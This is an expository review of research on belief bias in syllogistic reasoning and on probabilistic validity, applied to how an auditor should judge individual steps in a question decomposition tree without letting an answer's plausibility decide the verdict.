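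The police-dog problem from 1983 is a convenient test case because one pair of premises produces both kinds of conflict item. The premises are that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are vicious. The believable conclusion "some highly trained dogs are not police dogs" does not follow. The unbelievable conclusion "some police dogs are not highly trained" does follow, because the vicious police dogs cannot be highly trained. A good account has to explain why people accept the first conclusion and often reject the second.

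### Selective scrutiny and misinterpreted necessity

Evans, Barston and Pollard suggested two explanations for their results. The first was selective scrutiny, in which people look at the conclusion first. If they believe it, they accept it without checking the argument, and they turn to the premises only if they disbelieve it. They would therefore accept the believable police-dog conclusion at once. They would check the unbelievable one against the premises, and should accept it unless they make a logical mistake.

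Selective scrutiny explains why belief mattered more for invalid arguments. Taken literally, it also implies that validity makes no difference when people believe the conclusion. That was true in the first 1983 experiment, but in the other two, students accepted believable conclusions at least 20 percentage points more often when the argument was valid, so some must have been checking the logic.

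In the other explanation, misinterpreted necessity, people first work out what the premises imply, and they answer correctly if the premises force the conclusion or rule it out. Many conclusions are indeterminate, meaning that the premises allow them but do not force them. The correct verdict on these is "does not follow", but people who are unsure what "necessarily follows" means go by whether they believe the conclusion. The account therefore predicts that people will accept both the believable police-dog conclusion, which is indeterminate, and the unbelievable one, which is forced. The second prediction is its weak point, since the 1983 students rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions between 38 and 54 percent of the time.

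The two explanations make different predictions for problems without indeterminate conclusions. For example, the police-dog premises rule out "all police dogs are highly trained", so people can reject it without understanding the difference between "may" and "must". If people accept believable conclusions without checking, belief should still matter more for invalid arguments than for valid ones, but if belief only settles indeterminate cases, that difference should disappear. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992), in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, ran two experiments with such problems and found that the difference disappeared, which they took as strong support for misinterpreted necessity.

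Later experiments made both explanations look incomplete. Without neutral conclusions, the 1983 results could not show whether people were too ready to accept what they believed or too ready to reject what they disbelieved. *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* (Lambell, Evans and Handley, 1999) reports that when researchers added neutral conclusions, only unbelievable conclusions were accepted at a significantly different rate from the neutral ones. Selective scrutiny has trouble explaining this, because it holds that disbelief makes people check more carefully, and careful checking should not lead them to reject valid arguments.

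Evans, Handley and Harper (2001), in *Necessity, possibility and belief*, found that people were somewhat more likely to accept believable conclusions and markedly more likely to reject unbelievable ones. They asked some questions about whether a conclusion was necessary given the premises and others about whether it was possible. People rejected unbelievable conclusions more often than neutral ones under both questions. This suggests that belief bias does not come only from confusing "must" with "may", because it would then have vanished when the question was about "may".

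### Stopping the search too early

According to mental models theory, which Philip Johnson-Laird developed with several colleagues, people reason by imagining situations in which the premises are true. They build one such situation, or model, and check whether the conclusion holds in it. A careful reasoner then looks for other models in which the premises are true but the conclusion is false. The police-dog premises allow three arrangements.

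| Arrangement | "Some highly trained dogs are not police dogs" (believable) | "Some police dogs are not highly trained" (unbelievable) |
|---|---|---|
| No highly trained dog is a police dog | True | True |
| Some highly trained dogs are police dogs and some are not | True | True |
| Every highly trained dog is a police dog | False | True |

Only the third arrangement shows that the believable conclusion does not follow. Jane Oakhill and Johnson-Laird proposed that people stop looking once they have imagined an arrangement that fits a conclusion they believe, but keep looking if they disbelieve the conclusion. On this account, someone imagines the first arrangement, sees that the believable conclusion holds, and accepts it. They doubt the unbelievable conclusion, so they go on to the other arrangements, but it holds in those too.

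Newstead and his co-workers noticed that this account also explained their first two experiments, since further searching makes no difference when the premises determine whether the conclusion is true. They ran three more experiments to compare it with misinterpreted necessity, and all three strongly supported mental models theory. They concluded that people try to model the premises but fail to construct alternative models when the first one agrees with a believable conclusion.

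Early stopping, like misinterpreted necessity, does not explain why people reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. A person who searches all three arrangements finds no counterexample and should accept that the conclusion follows. Oakhill's group had found an effect of belief even on syllogisms that need only one model, where there is no further search to cut short. They could explain this effect by adding a filter that screens conclusions by believability, but Ball and Quayle (1999), in *The Effects of Belief and Logic in Syllogistic Reasoning*, call that addition ad hoc.

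Ball and Quayle tested early stopping by tracking students' eye movements while they judged syllogisms printed on cards. If people look for counterexamples only when they disbelieve a conclusion, they should spend longer on the premises after reading an unbelievable one. The 17 usable recordings showed no reliable sign of this, although the students were clearly biased, accepting 70 percent of believable conclusions and 40 percent of unbelievable ones. Students did go back to the premises when the problem was invalid, looking at them for longer after reading the conclusion than before. On valid problems the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

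The table of arrangements suggests why. The first model already gives the right answer to a valid problem, and no later model changes it. With an invalid problem, people have to hold several models in mind, and they may run out of working memory, the limited store for information they are using. Quayle and Ball proposed that people who run out are left unsure and fall back on belief as a second-best option, an explanation they called metacognitive uncertainty. It resembles misinterpreted necessity, except that people lose track of the problem instead of misunderstanding the question. It also fits an earlier finding in *Subjective confidence and the belief bias effect in syllogistic reasoning* (Quayle and Ball, 1997) that people were more confident in their answers to valid problems than to invalid ones, whether or not the conclusion was believable.

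The eye-tracking evidence is thin, however. Each student judged only four relevant syllogisms. The valid ones all had premises of the form "some A are B; no B are C", while the invalid ones all had the form "no A are B; some B are C". The extra looking could therefore come from the wording of the premises.

### Looking for support or for refutation

In selective processing theory, which Evans and Klauer's group both developed around 2000, belief affects the judgment in two ways. People start with a quick default answer, which is yes to a believable conclusion and no to an unbelievable one, and sometimes they stop there. If they do reason, they build only one model of the premises, trying for one in which a believable conclusion is true or an unbelievable one is false.

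Someone judging the believable police-dog conclusion immediately finds a supporting arrangement and accepts it. The default is to reject the unbelievable conclusion, but a person who reasons past the default looks for a refuting arrangement, fails to find one, and accepts the conclusion. Selective processing therefore explains both errors. It also explains why belief matters more for invalid arguments. An indeterminate conclusion has both supporting and refuting arrangements, so people find whichever kind they look for, while a valid conclusion has no refuting arrangement.

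If the default answer is quick and reasoning is slow, time pressure should increase belief bias. Evans and Curtis-Holmes tested this in 2005 by giving people ten seconds per syllogism. Belief bias rose substantially, and correct answers fell substantially. The experiment supports the idea that belief acts faster than logic in syllogisms, but it does little to distinguish selective processing from other explanations, because people who fall back on belief when reasoning fails would also do so more often if they ran out of time. Researchers later found that time pressure did not increase belief bias with if-then arguments.

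Measuring how long people spend on each part of a problem separates the accounts better. Edward Stupple and Linden Ball did this in *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* (2008). Their 48 students had to click on separate masked boxes on a screen to read each premise and the conclusion, while the computer recorded the time they spent on each. The unbelievable conclusions were false by definition, such as "some cats are not animals".

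Stupple and Ball also considered a parallel-process model that the psychologist Steven Sloman had proposed for reasoning in general. In this model, people work on a belief-based answer and a logical answer at the same time. When the answers disagree, people need time to resolve the conflict.

| Account | Premises that people should study longer |
|---|---|
| Selective scrutiny | Those of arguments with unbelievable conclusions |
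| Misinterpreted necessity, metacognitive uncertainty | Those of invalid arguments |
| Selective processing | No overall difference between believable and unbelievable conclusions |
| Parallel processes | Those of conflict items |

Students studied the premises of conflict items longer than those of other items, as only the parallel model had predicted. They also spent longer on invalid arguments, as the uncertainty account predicts. Believability on its own did not affect how long they took. Selective processing can explain part of the pattern, because people could spend a long time trying to refute a valid but unbelievable conclusion. But it does not explain why students also took longer over invalid arguments with believable conclusions than over valid ones.

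Stupple and Ball made half of the syllogisms harder by changing the order of the terms. People accepted believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones, by 20 points on the easier syllogisms and 32 points on the harder ones. Selective scrutiny does not predict this increase, because a harder argument should only make people's checks less accurate. The other accounts do, since they hold that people rely on belief for more decisions when problems are harder. They also predict that people will be worse at telling valid from invalid syllogisms on harder problems, but Stupple and Ball found no reliable drop.

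In 2006, Ball and three colleagues published an eye-movement study that showed a trend towards longer times on conflict items, which they interpreted as evidence for selective processing. Stupple and Ball argued that the study's materials were flawed because each premise pattern appeared only in valid problems or only in invalid ones. In *When logic and belief collide* (2011), Stupple, Ball and colleagues again measured response times and concluded that individual differences in them supported selective processing. Reasoning times have probably been more useful for ruling out selective scrutiny than for choosing between the other accounts.

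### Starting from the premises or from the conclusion

The students who thought aloud in 1983 showed less belief bias when they began with the premises, but they had chosen their own order. Lambell and colleagues assigned the order instead. Eighty Plymouth students each judged eight syllogisms based on the 1983 materials, with the conclusion either before or after the premises. Some saw the whole problem at once, while others saw the first part three seconds before the rest. The researchers expected students who saw the conclusion first to show more belief bias and reason less well.

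Students accepted 72 percent of believable conclusions and 44 percent of unbelievable ones. Changing the order of the premises and conclusion did not change the influence of belief. However, students were worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones in one of the conditions that put the conclusion first, so starting from the conclusion may harm reasoning without increasing bias.

This counts against selective scrutiny, in which the bias comes directly from looking at the conclusion first. It also suggests that the order in which the 1983 students mentioned things partly reflected how well they were reasoning. Ball and Quayle also doubted those recordings because people may stop talking when a problem gets hard, so a student who mentioned only the conclusion may still have thought about the premises. The manipulation was mild, though, because three seconds is short and students could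 read the problem in any order once all of it was on the screen.

Whether people see a conclusion at all may matter more than when they see it. Morley, Evans and Handley (2004), in *Belief bias and figural bias in syllogistic reasoning*, compared judging a given conclusion with producing one. People showed belief bias only when judging conclusions and figural bias only when producing them. Figural bias, the influence of the order of terms in the premises, is a sign that people are reasoning forward from the premises. People who are given a conclusion seem to reason backward from it. Oakhill's group did find effects of belief when people produced their own conclusions, so the contrast may not always be this clear.

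### When validity affects judgments of belief

Most of these accounts assume that belief is fast and easy while logic is slow and takes effort. If so, people asked only whether a conclusion is believable should answer quickly, and whether it follows should not affect their answers. Simon Handley and his colleagues tested this in *Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction* (2011) by asking people to judge the same kinds of argument either for validity or for believability. In the later experiments, judging believability took significantly longer than judging validity. People also tended to rate a conclusion as more believable when it followed from the premises.

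Whether validity or believability interferes more with judgments of the other depends on how hard the argument is. In *When fast logic meets slow belief*, Trippas, Thompson and Handley report that with simple arguments, validity disrupted judgments of belief more than belief disrupted judgments of validity. With complex arguments the reverse was true, and with moderately complex ones the interference was about equal. This pattern suggests that people begin processing both at once and that the easier one interferes with the other, so that belief bias appears when the logic is hard for them, not because belief always comes first.

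Some psychologists concluded that people have logical intuitions, an automatic sense of whether something follows. They pointed to experiments in which people rated valid arguments as more likeable, or even physically brighter, than invalid ones. People also take longer and feel less confident when belief and validity conflict, even if they give the biased answer. *Eye movements pupil dilation and conflict detection in reasoning* reports that conflict also affected gaze and pupil size, whether people were judging validity or believability. If this interpretation is right, people who give the biased answer sense that something is wrong but don't act on it.

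Recent work casts doubt on this reading because valid arguments often have surface features that invalid ones lack. For example, the argument "if the tumour disappears, the cancer is cured; the tumour disappears; so the cancer is cured" is valid, and its conclusion matches a clause in the first premise. Changing the conclusion to "the cancer progresses" would make the argument invalid and remove the match. People who simply prefer arguments with matching parts would therefore seem to be sensitive to logic.

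Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics*, separated matching from validity by using "pseudo-valid" arguments, which are invalid but have matching parts, such as "if the tumour disappears, the cancer is cured; the cancer is cured; so the tumour disappeared". They compared these with invalid arguments whose parts do not match. In their first experiment, with 202 students, validity raised the share of conclusions that students called believable by an estimated 48 percentage points, and pseudo-validity raised it by 46.

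They then taught the students logic. If people apply logic automatically when they judge belief, learning that the pseudo-valid form is invalid should weaken its effect on those judgments. In a second experiment with simpler arguments and stricter training, the effect of pseudo-validity on validity judgments fell from 93 points to 21, but its effect on belief judgments did not fall. Validity still affected belief judgments more than pseudo-validity did (72 points against 55), so a small part of the original finding may reflect real sensitivity to logic, though most of it seems to come from matching.

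Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, begin with an argument that many people accept, "all flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers". Researchers usually class this as a conflict item, because the conclusion is believable but does not follow. But if a person's quick intuition is that it does follow, belief and intuition agree, and the person notices no conflict. The conflict would appear with "all flowers need water; humans need water; so humans are flowers", where the same intuition clashes with belief. Some earlier experiments found this reversed pattern, with participants often faster or more confident on the supposed conflict items when the invalid arguments were of kinds that people commonly accept. A plausible but invalid step may therefore seem fine to an auditor.

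### If belief leaves discriminability unchanged

Selective scrutiny, misinterpreted necessity, early stopping and the reasoning stage of selective processing all predict that people are worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when they believe the conclusion. This is because people who skip the check, let belief settle indeterminate cases, stop at the first model or look only for support will accept valid and invalid arguments alike. The 2018 meta-analysis found almost no such difference on average. If it is right, none of these accounts can be the main explanation of belief bias. The experimental support for them is also weaker, because experiments such as those of Newstead's group tested how well each account explained the interaction between logic and belief, and that interaction may be largely a product of how researchers measured it.

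What survives is an account in which belief adds to the case for a conclusion by the same amount whether or not it follows. The default answer in selective processing works like this, as does a lower threshold for plausible conclusions. So does a simple version of the parallel model. Suppose a person's logical process says yes to 90 percent of valid arguments and 10 percent of invalid ones, and their belief process says yes to 90 percent of believable conclusions and 10 percent of unbelievable ones. If they follow the logical process 40 percent of the time and the belief process otherwise, they will accept:

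| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 90% | 42% |
| Invalid | 58% | 10% |

Belief bias is severe in these numbers, and yet d′ is 1.08 for both kinds of conclusion.

The other accounts may still describe some people. Trippas and colleagues found that belief affected reasoning in some of their forced-choice experiments, and that stronger reasoners were worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable than when they were unbelievable. This would make sense if only stronger reasoners usually look for counterexamples, because belief can only cut short a search that the person would otherwise have made. Weaker reasoners may accept or reject conclusions by belief without searching, and so be equally poor at judging both kinds.

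### What the auditor is doing

An auditor who accepts a bad step because its conclusion is plausible could be making any of these mistakes. An example of such a step is going from "the Nile crosses several countries; the Thames stays in one" to "the Nile is longer".

Under selective scrutiny, the auditor reads "the Nile", agrees and never considers the child answers. The same can happen under selective processing, if the auditor stops at the quick default answer. Under misinterpreted necessity, the auditor reads the child answers, sees that they are compatible with the Nile being longer, and treats that as enough. Under metacognitive uncertainty, the auditor tries to work out whether the answer follows, loses track and goes with what they know about the rivers.

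If early stopping is to blame, the auditor imagines a long river running through several countries and a short one inside a single country, then stops before imagining a short river that crosses a border. Under selective processing, an auditor who goes beyond the default answer is looking for a way to make the step work. They may supply the missing premise that rivers crossing more countries are longer, and feel that they have checked the step carefully.

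In the parallel model, the auditor may have noticed that the child answers give no lengths, but their confidence in the answer outweighed that doubt. The matching research suggests that some auditors would not have the doubt at all, because a step whose parts seem to fit together can seem valid as well as true.

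## When an answer's plausibility is evidence about the step behind it

Psychologists treat belief bias as a mistake, and in their experiments it is one, because participants have to judge only whether the conclusion follows. Outside the laboratory, an answer's plausibility can be evidence about the reasoning behind it. If every input to an analysis looks right but the answer is absurd, a step in between is probably wrong, and a careful reviewer would look for it. Philosophers who study how uncertainty passes from premises to conclusions have made this argument precise.

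### How improbable a valid conclusion can be

The definition of validity covers only what happens when the premises are true. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, asks what people should think of a conclusion when they recognise that the argument is valid but are unsure of its premises. She defines a statement's uncertainty as one minus its probability. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. If an argument has two premises, each with a probability of 0.9, their uncertainties are 0.1 each, so the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 0.2 and its probability is at least 0.8.

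Edgington demonstrates the rule with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. The box represents all possibilities, and each match covers those in which one premise is true. The matches have a combined length of 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7 to fit lengthwise in the box. Both premises are true in the overlap, so the conclusion of a valid argument is true there too and has a probability of at least 0.7. The probability may be higher, because the conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For an argument with more premises, one can join two of them into a single statement and repeat the procedure.

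Edgington credits the philosopher Ernest Adams with first recognising the importance of this rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces the theorem to a 1966 paper by Patrick Suppes. Adams used the rule to define an argument as probabilistically valid, or p-valid, if no consistent assignment of probabilities makes the uncertainty of its conclusion greater than the total uncertainty of its premises.

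The guarantee weakens quickly as premises become more numerous or less certain.

| Number of premises | Probability of each | Lowest possible probability of a valid conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, point out that the premises' uncertainties can add up in full when the conclusion depends on every premise. For example, in a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket will almost certainly lose, but the conclusion that no ticket will win is false. A valid step from twenty child answers, each 95 percent probable, can likewise produce an answer that is almost certainly wrong. An implausible answer is therefore weaker evidence against a step that draws on many child answers.

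### The argument for using plausibility

Suppose an auditor is checking a step with two child answers. The auditor's credence in a statement is the probability that the auditor privately gives it. The case for letting the answer's plausibility count then runs as follows:

1. If the step is valid, its answer is at least as probable as the two child answers taken together.
2. The auditor has a credence of 0.9 in each child answer, so the two together are at least 0.8 probable.
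3. The auditor has a credence of 0.3 in the node's answer.
4. So either the step is invalid or at least one of these three credences is wrong.
5. The auditor trusts the credences more than their own ability to see whether the step is valid.
6. So the auditor should think that the step is probably invalid.

The first four lines of the argument are sound, and the dispute is about the fifth. An experienced engineer who reads that a footbridge will weigh less than a bicycle has good reason to trust their belief that this is wrong over a quick check of the algebra. But an auditor may know little about the subject, in which case a credence of 0.3 in the answer is only a hunch.

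The argument also works in only one direction, because the rule sets a minimum for the conclusion's probability but no maximum. A plausible answer therefore never conflicts with the child answers in this way, and the rule gives no reason to pass the step. Probability theory does set a maximum for some if-then arguments. *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning* (Evans, Thompson and Over, 2015) gives the example of someone who is 80 percent sure that a journal will accept Dr Adler's paper if she submits it there, and 50 percent sure that she will. If she submits it to an unknown journal instead, the chance of acceptance could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so the overall chance must be between 40 and 90 percent. Someone who puts it at 95 percent has made a mistake, but the mistake is in their credences and doesn't depend on whether anyone's argument is valid.

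Edgington has a pair of examples in which a low credence in the conclusion exposes a bad step. Suppose it is 90 percent likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test and 80 percent likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue. It must then be at least 70 percent likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. Now suppose that these are the chances that Mary will beat John and that John will beat Sue in a tennis tournament. They put no limit on the chance that Mary will beat Sue, because Sue could beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue. An auditor who carelessly treats the tennis argument like the one about marks, but thinks Sue is the better player, will notice that the conclusion clashes with that belief and may find the flaw. An auditor who thinks Mary is the better player won't get that warning.

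### Whether people respect the limit

Evans, who led the 1983 experiments, had come to think by 2015 that the traditional task was a poor guide to everyday reasoning. He and his co-authors argued that people seldom reason from assumptions and mostly reason from beliefs they hold with varying confidence. They therefore asked 46 students at the University of Saskatchewan to rate the probability of premises and conclusions. The materials were 48 if-then statements about cause and effect, along with their separate parts. One statement linked wider use of sunscreen to fewer cases of skin cancer. Half of the students rated the statements scattered through long lists. The other half saw them as arguments, with the premises under "given" and the conclusion under "therefore".

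The researchers used each student's own ratings of the premises to work out the lowest probability that the student could consistently give the conclusion. They did this only for the 24 more believable if-then statements, because doubtful premises allow almost any conclusion. Students who saw the statements as arguments rated the conclusion at least that probable 87 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for those who saw them as lists. Random ratings would often have done so too. After a correction for chance, the two groups were only 9 and 2.5 points above guessing, so seeing the statements as an argument helped only a little.

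The students kept to the limit as well on one invalid form, where it doesn't apply, as on the simplest valid one. The valid form is "if more people use sunscreen, skin cancer will fall; more people will use it; so skin cancer will fall". The invalid form has the same first premise, but adds "skin cancer will fall" and concludes that more people will use sunscreen. Evans and colleagues suggest that the students may have read "if" as working in both directions. Whatever the reason, a feeling that confidence should carry over from premises to conclusion did not distinguish the valid form from the invalid one.

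The students' credences were also inconsistent. On average, they gave events a probability of 52 percent and the negations of those events 39 percent, although the two must add up to 100. An auditor who relies on the fifth line of the argument is relying on credences like these.

### How strong the evidence is

The rule about uncertainties only detects a clash. Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, can show how much an implausible answer should matter. Suppose that 90 percent of the steps in some decomposition are valid, and that implausible answers come from 5 percent of valid steps and 50 percent of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 steps, there would be:

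| | Plausible answer | Implausible answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid step | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Invalid step | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

Of the 95 steps with implausible answers, 45 are valid, so an implausible answer lowers the probability that the step is valid from 0.90 to about 0.47. Of the 905 steps with plausible answers, 855 are valid, so a plausible answer raises the probability to about 0.94. An implausible answer is much stronger evidence because it divides the odds of validity by ten, while a plausible answer slightly less than doubles them.

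These figures are invented, but an implausible answer counts against a step whenever invalid steps produce such answers more often than valid ones do. The 1983 experimenters deliberately removed this connection by using each conclusion equally often in valid and invalid arguments. At best, their students were relying on a habit that is useful elsewhere but could not help them here. This excuses them only in part, because the experimenters had told them to judge the inference alone.

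The Bayesian argument implies that a weak judge of validity who wants to be right as often as possible should pass every step with a plausible answer, whatever their own check suggests. The unbiased judge described earlier was right about 63 percent of laboratory arguments. If the judge's impression of a step is independent of how plausible its answer is, an impression that the step is valid multiplies the odds that it is valid by about 1.7, and an impression that it is invalid multiplies them by about 0.6. A step that has a plausible answer but looks invalid to this judge therefore still has a 0.91 probability of being valid. Passing every such step would let through all 50 invalid steps with plausible answers, which nobody can catch by looking at the answer.

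### Reasons to leave plausibility out of the verdict

A false child answer can validly lead to a false parent answer, as when the answer that the Nile is 250 km long led to the answer that the Thames is longer. If an auditor gives the child answer about the Nile a probability of 0.01 and the one about the Thames 0.99, their uncertainties are 0.99 and 0.01. These add up to 1, so the parent answer can have any probability without counting against the step.

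The evidence is also weaker when child answers are often wrong. If bad child answers make 30 percent of valid steps produce implausible answers, instead of 5 percent, then the implausible answers come from 270 valid steps and 50 invalid ones. The probability that a step with an implausible answer is valid is then 0.84, only a little below the 0.90 that the auditor started with. So plausibility is least informative in a tree full of errors, where a supervisor most needs to know which node is at fault.

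A step auditor has a more basic reason to ignore the answer's plausibility. The auditor takes the child answers as given, which amounts to assigning them a probability of 1. A credence of 0.3 in the node's answer comes from the auditor's view of the real world, where the child answers may be false. The auditor would instead need the probability of the answer supposing that the child answers are true, and working that out is the audit itself.

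Double counting is another problem, because the supervisor who receives the verdict usually has a view of the answer too. Suppose that an auditor takes the implausible answer into account and reports a 47 percent chance that the step is valid. The supervisor assumes that this figure reflects only the reasoning, notices that the answer is implausible, and divides the odds by ten, as the auditor already had. The estimate falls to about 8 percent without any new evidence. The supervisor could correct the error by finding out how much plausibility influenced the auditor, but can't tell this from a bare "follows" or "does not follow". If the auditor judges only the inference, the supervisor can add the plausibility of the answer once, and no information is lost.

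Plausibility is also useless as evidence where the auditor's beliefs are wrong. Most people think Los Angeles lies west of Reno, because California lies west of Nevada. The child answers "Reno is at about 119.8 degrees west" and "Los Angeles is at about 118.2 degrees west" validly imply that Reno is further west, which is true. An auditor who marks this step invalid because its answer sounds wrong rejects the reasoning that would have corrected their mistake. People decompose questions because they don't already know the answers, so surprising but correct answers are among the most valuable results of a decomposition.

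An auditor might still reread a step because its answer is implausible, then judge the step on what the second reading finds. That is safer than letting the answer decide the verdict. But if only steps with implausible answers are reread, the 50 invalid steps with plausible answers are read only once.

### When the auditor doubts the child answers

In an audit, the auditor may disbelieve the child answers as well as the node's answer. People find it hard to reason from statements they disbelieve. Evans, Thompson and Over give this example: if the UK builds more nuclear power plants, the environment will be safer; the UK will build more; therefore, the environment will be safer. Because they reject the first premise, many people say the conclusion doesn't follow, even though the argument's form is very simple.

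Thompson (1996), in *Reasoning from False Premises*, gave people arguments with believable, unbelievable or neutral premises. They accepted conclusions more often when the premises were believable, for both valid and invalid arguments. Thompson proposed that people first analyse the logic and then apply a filter that rejects conclusions that are unbelievable or rest on unbelievable premises. Neutral premises did not increase acceptance the way believable ones did. Auditors in the middle of a tree often have no opinion about the child answers, so they may be stricter with such steps than with equally good steps from familiar facts.

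More recently, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, asked whether people's inferences from if-then premises respected probability theory. For most of the arguments, people did better than chance, whether or not the premises were believable. Their most common error was being too unsure of arguments with unbelievable premises.

Belief bias can also weaken when people doubt the premises. Cherubini, Garnham and colleagues (1998), in *Can any ostrich fly?*, tested British and Italian participants and found that belief bias disappeared when the premises contradicted what people already knew. Solcz (2011), in *Not All Syllogisms Are Created Equal*, also found that in syllogisms made of "some" and "no" statements, the conclusion's believability mattered only if the premises were believable. With chains of if-then statements, it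 mattered either way.

The results for "some" and "no" statements are what one would expect if people were using plausibility rationally. An absurd conclusion suggests a bad inference when the premises are sensible, but not when the premises are absurd too. Solcz's other experiments don't fit this explanation well. Belief bias returned for arguments with unbelievable premises when she told people to assume that the premises were true, and also when she put "if" before the premises. Someone who accepts an absurd premise for the sake of argument has no good reason to doubt the inference because its conclusion is absurd.

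Solcz instead proposes that people check factual-sounding premises before they start reasoning, and ignore the content of the problem if the premises are unbelievable. The word "if", she suggests, leads them to suppose that the premises are true and doubt them only afterwards. Her participants remembered less of the content of "some" and "no" syllogisms when the premises were unbelievable, which supports this. Step auditors are told to take the child answers as given, which is the same instruction that brought the bias back. They still need it, because without it they might reject valid steps whose inputs are doubtful.

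Child answers that are slightly wrong may cause more trouble than obviously wrong ones. In two studies described in *A Curious Belief-Bias Effect*, people found it easier to accept a false conclusion when it came from clearly false premises than when it came from fairly believable ones. The proposed explanation is that instructions to reason logically help people hold back what they know, and that this is easier when the premises are plainly untrue. An auditor who reads that the Nile is 250 km long may treat the step as an exercise and judge it correctly. If the child answers are only a little off, the auditor's knowledge of the subject can still influence the judgment.

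### What "follows" means when a step is not deductive

Most steps in a real analysis are meant to support their conclusions without guaranteeing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is someone who has seen a thousand swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. This step is invalid by the strict definition, and an auditor who applied that definition would fail nearly every step that draws on evidence. The supervisor therefore has to choose another meaning for "follows", and under each candidate the conclusion's plausibility again affects the judgment.

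One option is to add the missing premise, which turns the step into a deduction. Evans and colleagues analyse an example from Conan Doyle in which Sherlock Holmes knows that Watson has been to the post office and has not written a letter, and concludes that he sent a telegram. The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that Watson went there to send either a letter or a telegram. The only remaining doubt is whether that premise is true, which someone can check like any other child answer.

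But this method can be abused, because any step becomes valid if one adds the premise "if the child answers are true, so is the node's answer". For the bad river step, that premise would be "if the Nile crosses several countries and the Thames stays in one, the Nile is longer". On one reading of "if", the premise is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. On another, its probability is the probability of the second part given the first. The Nile is certainly longer, which makes the premise almost certain on both readings, even though crossing borders has nothing to do with length.

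A better test of an if-then statement is whether the first part makes the second part more likely than it would otherwise be. Evans and colleagues mention a measure of this, delta-p, and report that earlier studies did not find people interpreting causal if-then statements this way. An auditor can also insist on a general premise, such as "rivers that cross more countries are longer", which can be tested against other rivers.

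A second option is to let "follows" mean that the child answers make the node's answer probable. *Rational argument, rational inference* describes work by Hahn and Oaksford that judges informal arguments by Bayesian probability, on the grounds that logic is of little help with most of them. By this standard, the auditor has to consider how plausible the answer was before the evidence. Suppose the child answers are that a patient tested positive, that the test detects 90 percent of cases, and that it gives a false alarm for 5 percent of healthy people. The chance that this patient has the disease is about 15 percent if 1 percent of such patients have it, and about 89 percent if 30 percent do. The auditor therefore can't tell whether "the patient has the disease" follows without knowing how common the disease is among such patients. That figure should be a child answer, so that the auditor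 doesn't supply it from memory or intuition.

Alternatively, the auditor can report only how strongly the child answers support the node's answer. For example, a positive result is 18 times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one, however common the disease is. Whoever combines the verdicts then accounts for the answer's plausibility. This kind of verdict is easy to give when the child answers include a test's error rates, but for most evidence no one has measured error rates. The auditor then has to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the answer were false, and someone who already believes the answer may find that hard to imagine.

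Even steps that look like simple arithmetic can depend on such judgments. Adams and Levine describe a telephone survey in which 629 of 1,000 people say they are Democrats. The 1,000 reports strictly entail that exactly 629 of the people are Democrats, but if each report has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the rule about uncertainties doesn't guarantee that conclusion any probability above zero. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats is much safer, because it is false only if at least 30 of the 629 reports are wrong. Adams and Levine's refined version of the rule, for premises that back each other up, puts the probability of this second conclusion at 0.79 or more. If the errors are independent, it is practically certain.

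The difference between 0.79 and near certainty comes entirely from the assumption of independence, which none of the 1,000 reports contains. One interviewer who filled in a stack of forms without making the calls could make it false. Judging that assumption is part of auditing the step, so the auditor has to use what they know about how surveys go wrong while ignoring what they think about the number of Democrats. Barton, Fugelsang and Smilek, in *Inhibiting beliefs demands attention*, compared how people reason about material on which they do and don't have relevant beliefs. They concluded that holding beliefs back takes attention, which the auditor also needs for judging the step.

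## What instructions, logic training and reasoning ability change

The simplest way to keep plausibility out of an audit is to tell the auditor to judge only whether the step follows. The students in the third 1983 experiment received that instruction, including the words "if, and only if", and still got most of the conflict items wrong. A supervisor could also explain the task more fully, train the auditor, or look for an auditor who reasons well. Psychologists have studied all of these, and their findings depend a good deal on how they scored the answers.

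### Stronger instructions

Stressing that a conclusion has to be necessary does not reliably remove belief bias. Such "augmented" instructions should help if people accept invalid arguments because they don't understand "necessarily follows". When Newstead and colleagues tried them in 1992, the bias seemed to disappear, according to Trippas's *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias* (2013). Evans, Newstead and two colleagues retested this in *Debiasing by instruction* (1994). The bias persisted in their first experiment, which used augmented instructions. They then copied the 1992 condition exactly, including its neutral conclusions, and belief again had a significant effect.

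A third experiment did reduce the bias, using elaborated instructions that did not specifically mention logical necessity. This counts against the idea that people misunderstand logical necessity, since explaining it should then have helped most. Similarly, in Barston's earlier thesis, extended instruction on logical interpretation failed to remove the larger effect of belief on invalid arguments. Evans and his co-authors concluded that elaborated instructions can reduce belief bias but not eliminate it.

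*Debiasing Reasoning*, Crane's 2015 doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, reproduces the augmented instructions that Evan Heit and Caren Rotello used when they repeated this work in 2014. The standard instructions tell people to assume that the premises are true and to answer "valid" only if the conclusion follows. The augmented instructions add that a merely possible conclusion is not acceptable, and that anyone who is not absolutely sure must answer "not valid". The first addition explains validity, but the second only asks people to be stricter.

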